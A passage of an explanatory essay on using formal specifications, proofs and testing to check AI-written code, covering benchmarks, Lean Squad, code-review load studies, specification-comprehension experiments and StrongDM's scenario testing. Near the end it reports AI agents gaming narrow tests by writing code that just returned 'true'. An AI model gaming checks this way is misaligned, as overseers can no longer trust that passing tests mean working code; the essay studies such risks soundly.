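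Language models have done much worse at specifying whole systems. AI4FM, a research group at Loyola University Chicago, tested 30 models from eight families on 205 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state changes over time. Engineers use TLA+ when the order of events matters, such as when several cash machines share one account. The best model got the meaning right in 8.6% of cases, and larger models were not reliably better.

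That study dates from March 2026, and a low score is weak evidence about what models will do next. Claude was proving properties of entire libraries only a year after Verina's 3.6% result for proofs. The contrast between the two benchmarks is more likely to remain relevant, because a model can be good at stating what one function returns and still be bad at stating how a system should behave over time. The second skill is closer to what a bank needs.

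*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) went further, with almost no human involvement. It is an automated GitHub workflow in which AI agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems about it in Lean. On three real codebases, it produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

A specification copied faithfully from the code would have described the autopilot's bugs as correct behaviour, so the agents must have had some idea of what the autopilot was supposed to do. They could plausibly have got it from names, comments, documentation or general knowledge of how such software works. An inferred specification can therefore be useful even if nobody has approved it, because engineers can look for bugs where it conflicts with the code. It is less useful as a guarantee, because somebody still has to decide which of the two is wrong when they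 conflict, and both may contain the same mistake when they agree.

Some specifications don't need approval one by one. The same 2025 newsletter describes a system called proof-carrying code completions, which puts Drexler's argument into practice. The user chooses a general safety property, such as not letting file names reach outside a permitted folder, and writes no formal logic. A tool automatically generates a precondition for every dangerous function call, and the language model must prove that its code meets each one.

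The usual reply is that someone must still confirm intent. Chechik and colleagues give part of the reason: language models offer no guarantee about the specifications they generate, so new ways to validate them will be crucial. That reason alone rests on today's error rates, which may keep falling. A better argument holds even if models make no errors. Benchmarks such as Verina come with reference answers, so somebody has already settled what each description means. "At most 500 a day" has no reference answer, and a flawless model could write both readings without being able to tell from the sentence which one the bank wanted.

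The model might work out the answer from other sources. The bank's terms and conditions may define a day, or the old software may show how the bank has always counted. A model that reads all of this could settle most questions without asking anyone, often better than a busy manager would. So the objection succeeds against the claim that *writing* specifications will stay scarce, and it means people have considerably less to confirm.

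How much remains depends on how well tools select what to show. An engineer who spent two minutes on each of Lean Squad's 1,200 theorems would need 40 hours to read them all. Many are presumably intermediate steps that nobody needs to read, and a good tool would pick out the few that involve a choice. For the cash machine, that might leave a single question about two withdrawals around midnight. If the bank has never decided what it means by a day, no document contains the answer, and somebody with the authority has to decide.

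## Reviewing specifications instead of code, compared with testing and code review

Atlas Computing argued that human review would struggle to keep up with AI-generated code. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, likewise linked the need for formal verification to how fast such code is spreading. Reviewing specifications should scale better for three reasons:

- a specification is shorter than the code that meets it;
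- it can stay the same while an AI rewrites the code;
- a proof covers every input, including those that no tester thought of.

Kleppmann compares the result to using a compiler. Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces, and with a proof they could skip reading AI-written code too.

Covering every input is an advantage because testing every input can be impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible input pairs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

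A single pair of inputs that fails can matter. Suppose the function divides one signed 32-bit integer by another, and its precondition rules out dividing by zero. These integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so dividing the lowest by −1 gives a result one too large to store. Every other allowed pair works. Purely random testing would almost certainly miss this case, while an attempt to prove the function correct would fail there. Property-based testing tools would probably find it within seconds, because they usually try extreme values early. Proof has a bigger advantage over testing when the failure isn't at an obvious extreme.

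### Code review under strain

There is good evidence that people can't keep reading all the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

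Reviewers mostly coped by reading less. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers there wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

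Yet at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Human review was declining, as Atlas Computing expected, but the company doesn't seem to have suffered much for it. Someone who thinks tests and AI reviewers are good enough could cite the study as a reason not to bother with formal specifications.

However, undone changes are a crude measure of quality, because they only capture problems that somebody notices soon and fixes by reversing the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. None of these figures include security holes that nobody has found yet.

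### Software that nobody can specify

Mike Dodds, in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), argues that most software has no formal specification and that for much of it nobody could write one. This objection comes from inside the field, since Galois does formal verification for clients. Dodds imagines aliens who demand a verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year. That would be extremely expensive but possible, since people have verified a compiler before. But nobody would know how to start verifying a web browser, because nobody can say formally what a browser is.

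Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF format for DARPA. PDF has a well-maintained standard, which should have made this easier, but PDF readers try to open as many files as they can, including malformed ones, and each repairs the mistakes slightly differently. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The finished specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what Galois thought they should do.

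This is harder to fix than the cash machine's ambiguous "day". A tool can prompt the bank to clarify what it means, but nobody has the authority to answer for every PDF reader. Dodds expects that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. That prediction supports the claim that specification is the bottleneck, but it also suggests that better tools won't remove it.

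The best reply is that a specification can cover only a few critical properties. Dodds gives the example of the Rust compiler, which guarantees that a program in the safe part of the language won't make memory errors, whatever else it does. Engineers could similarly try to prove that a browser never lets one website read what it has stored for another. They would need an exception for sites that choose to share data, but they wouldn't need to define a browser. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries show that this approach can work on a large scale. In a blog post responding to Kleppmann, Congdon suggests modelling a system to find the components its correctness most depends on, then proving only the most critical of those correct.

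This reply works, but it narrows the thesis. If a proof shows that the browser keeps websites' data apart, people can stop checking its code for leaks between sites. The browser might still display a price wrongly, and people would need another way to find that out.

### Whether specifications are short and stable

Partial specifications also help address the complaint that a full specification can be as long and hard to read as the code. An engineer at the database company MongoDB describes people who try to write one huge TLA+ specification for a whole system, find it not much easier to understand than the code, and give up. The engineer recommends writing several small specifications, each covering one aspect of the system. The same complaint appears on the programming blog Haskell for all, about an informal specification meant for coding agents, parts of which read like code.

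*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) points out that even a simple Dafny method that evaluates a quadratic may need more lines of annotation than of code. But some annotations only help the verifier find the proof, so reviewers can ignore those and read just the precondition and postcondition.

A more serious problem is that keeping a specification short can make it harder to prove code against it. Short specifications are often short because they leave out details that the proof needs. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains that a specification engineers can connect to code by proof is much harder to write than a more abstract one. AI may help by writing the layers between the specification and the code, as it did for much of the xv6 kernel.

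Whether a specification has to change depends on why the code changes. A sorting function's specification can stay the same however often the code is rewritten for speed, but a payroll system's has to change whenever the tax rules do. Dodds lists stability among the marks of a useful specification, and describes clients who respond to a mismatch by saying they changed that behaviour six months ago. If requirements change every week, someone has to review the specification every week too.

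### Testing the same properties without a proof

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library with about a million users, and objects to trying to verify the billions of numbers inside an AI model, and to proofs about the physical world that depend on an unproven model of it. For example, one proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, although biologists don't know what much of human DNA does.

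The more relevant challenge comes from property-based testing, in which tools such as Hypothesis test a property directly on the code, without a proof or a full specification. Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, favours this for most people and considers formal methods niche, according to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), a machine-made summary of Wayne's discussion of AI and formal verification on the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer. Wayne expects AI to make formal methods more popular, from perhaps 0.1% to 0.3%, but not mainstream.

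One example from the interview is a program that finds the file with the most lines in a folder. Specifying it fully means deciding what counts as a line break, what to do about unreadable files, and whether to follow links to other folders. A program that gets the answer right 99% of the time is nearly always good enough.

Property-based testing still needs someone to state the property. For `largest`, the tool would generate lists and check both clauses of the postcondition on each result. People would still review a short statement instead of code, and would lose only the guarantee that the postcondition holds for every input. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a proof is worth the effort, which has fallen sharply. Deciding how to handle links and line breaks hasn't become much easier. A tester can avoid some of those decisions by not generating folders that raise them,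 but then won't learn how the code handles such folders.

Testing also has the advantage of running the real system, which would still matter if proofs became easier to produce. In *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist* (2026), Wayne describes a trade-off between checking every behaviour of a simplified model and using property-based testing to check a sample of the real system's behaviour. Keynote slides by Kim (2026) describe engineers who had verified the core logic of an authorization system but still had to test their assumptions about the software around it.

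Testing can also expose mistakes in the specification. According to slides from a February 2026 talk published by the Topos Institute, property-based testing found more than 200 faults in AutoSAR, basic software for cars. More than 100 of these were inconsistencies in the standard itself.

### Whether people notice a wrong specification

Reviewing specifications is useful only if reviewers notice the mistakes. The most direct experiment on this is in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). They showed 62 people positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it might lose, or no plan could meet it.

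On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. They did worst on the most dangerous specifications, those that allowed a loss, possibly because they stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Translating the formulas into English didn't significantly improve accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were about as confident when wrong as when right.

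Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, found 65% accuracy, and training with feedback made no significant difference.

These results are worrying for the thesis, but they don't give an error rate for software engineers. Most of the original 62 participants had little or no background in formal methods, and predicting every path across a game board is probably harder than checking a postcondition for sorting. Still, they missed the important kind of mistake. A correct function meets the weak specification of `largest`, so to see the problem a reviewer has to imagine an incorrect function that also meets it, such as one that returns the largest number plus one.

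Code may be no easier to check than a specification. Snook (2001), in *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification*, gave 18 students a specification in the formal notation Z and another 18 a Java program that implemented it. The two groups understood the system about equally well, with average scores of 8.3 and 8.9 out of 22. Snook had deliberately given the specification and the code the same structure, so the experiment didn't test the benefit of a much shorter specification. The Z specification also accidentally contained three errors, one of them serious. None of its readers commented on them, though nobody had asked them to look for mistakes.

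More recent evidence is more favorable to human reviewers. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 Lean problems in which people compared each part of the formal statement with a plain-language description. The reviewers caught 12 of the 14 problems known to have specification errors, including nine that had gone undetected during proving. The two they missed were found during proving. The problems were small and separate, each with a clear description to compare against, and both methods may have missed other errors.

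Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs that AI models had proved correct and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones.

None of these researchers ran the comparison most needed to test the thesis, which is to give one group a specification and another the code, then count the mistakes each group finds. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the right specification from several and showing them examples of what each allows. The question about two withdrawals around midnight does both. Congdon argues that without such help, reviewing an AI-written specification is useless unless the reviewer knows the notation well enough to find holes in it.

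### Two other ways to stop reading code

Some engineers want people to stop reading code but don't ask them to read formal logic instead. In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, Brooker, who works on databases at Amazon Web Services, proposes specifications written mostly in words, with pictures and snippets where they help. They only rarely include exact statements in Lean or TLA+. Under this proposal, people keep revising the specification, and AI agents update the code to match.

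This approach suits software whose requirements nobody fully knows at the start, which Brooker thinks is nearly all software. A browser team could start working this way now. But no proof checker can compare code with a paragraph of English, so the team would have to trust the AI's interpretation or test the result.

The security software company StrongDM relies on testing. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team there whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. At first the agents cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing code that simply returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, which are complete user stories often stored outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team estimates what fraction of all runs would satisfy a user.

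The team built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI per engineer. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, doubts the approach is attractive at that price and was surprised that anyone would build security software from unreviewed AI code.

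Scenarios can cover things that are very hard to formalize, such as whether an error message is helpful, but they can miss rare failures. If 3,000 independent runs all succeed, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. That assumes the judge makes no mistakes and real use resembles the scenarios. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail hundreds of times daily, and an attacker would look for requests that the scenarios left out.

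StrongDM's software manages who may use which services, so it is a good candidate for combining the two approaches. The specification "Nobody gets access that an administrator hasn't granted" is short, unlikely to change much, and important enough to prove. Scenarios could cover the rest of the product.
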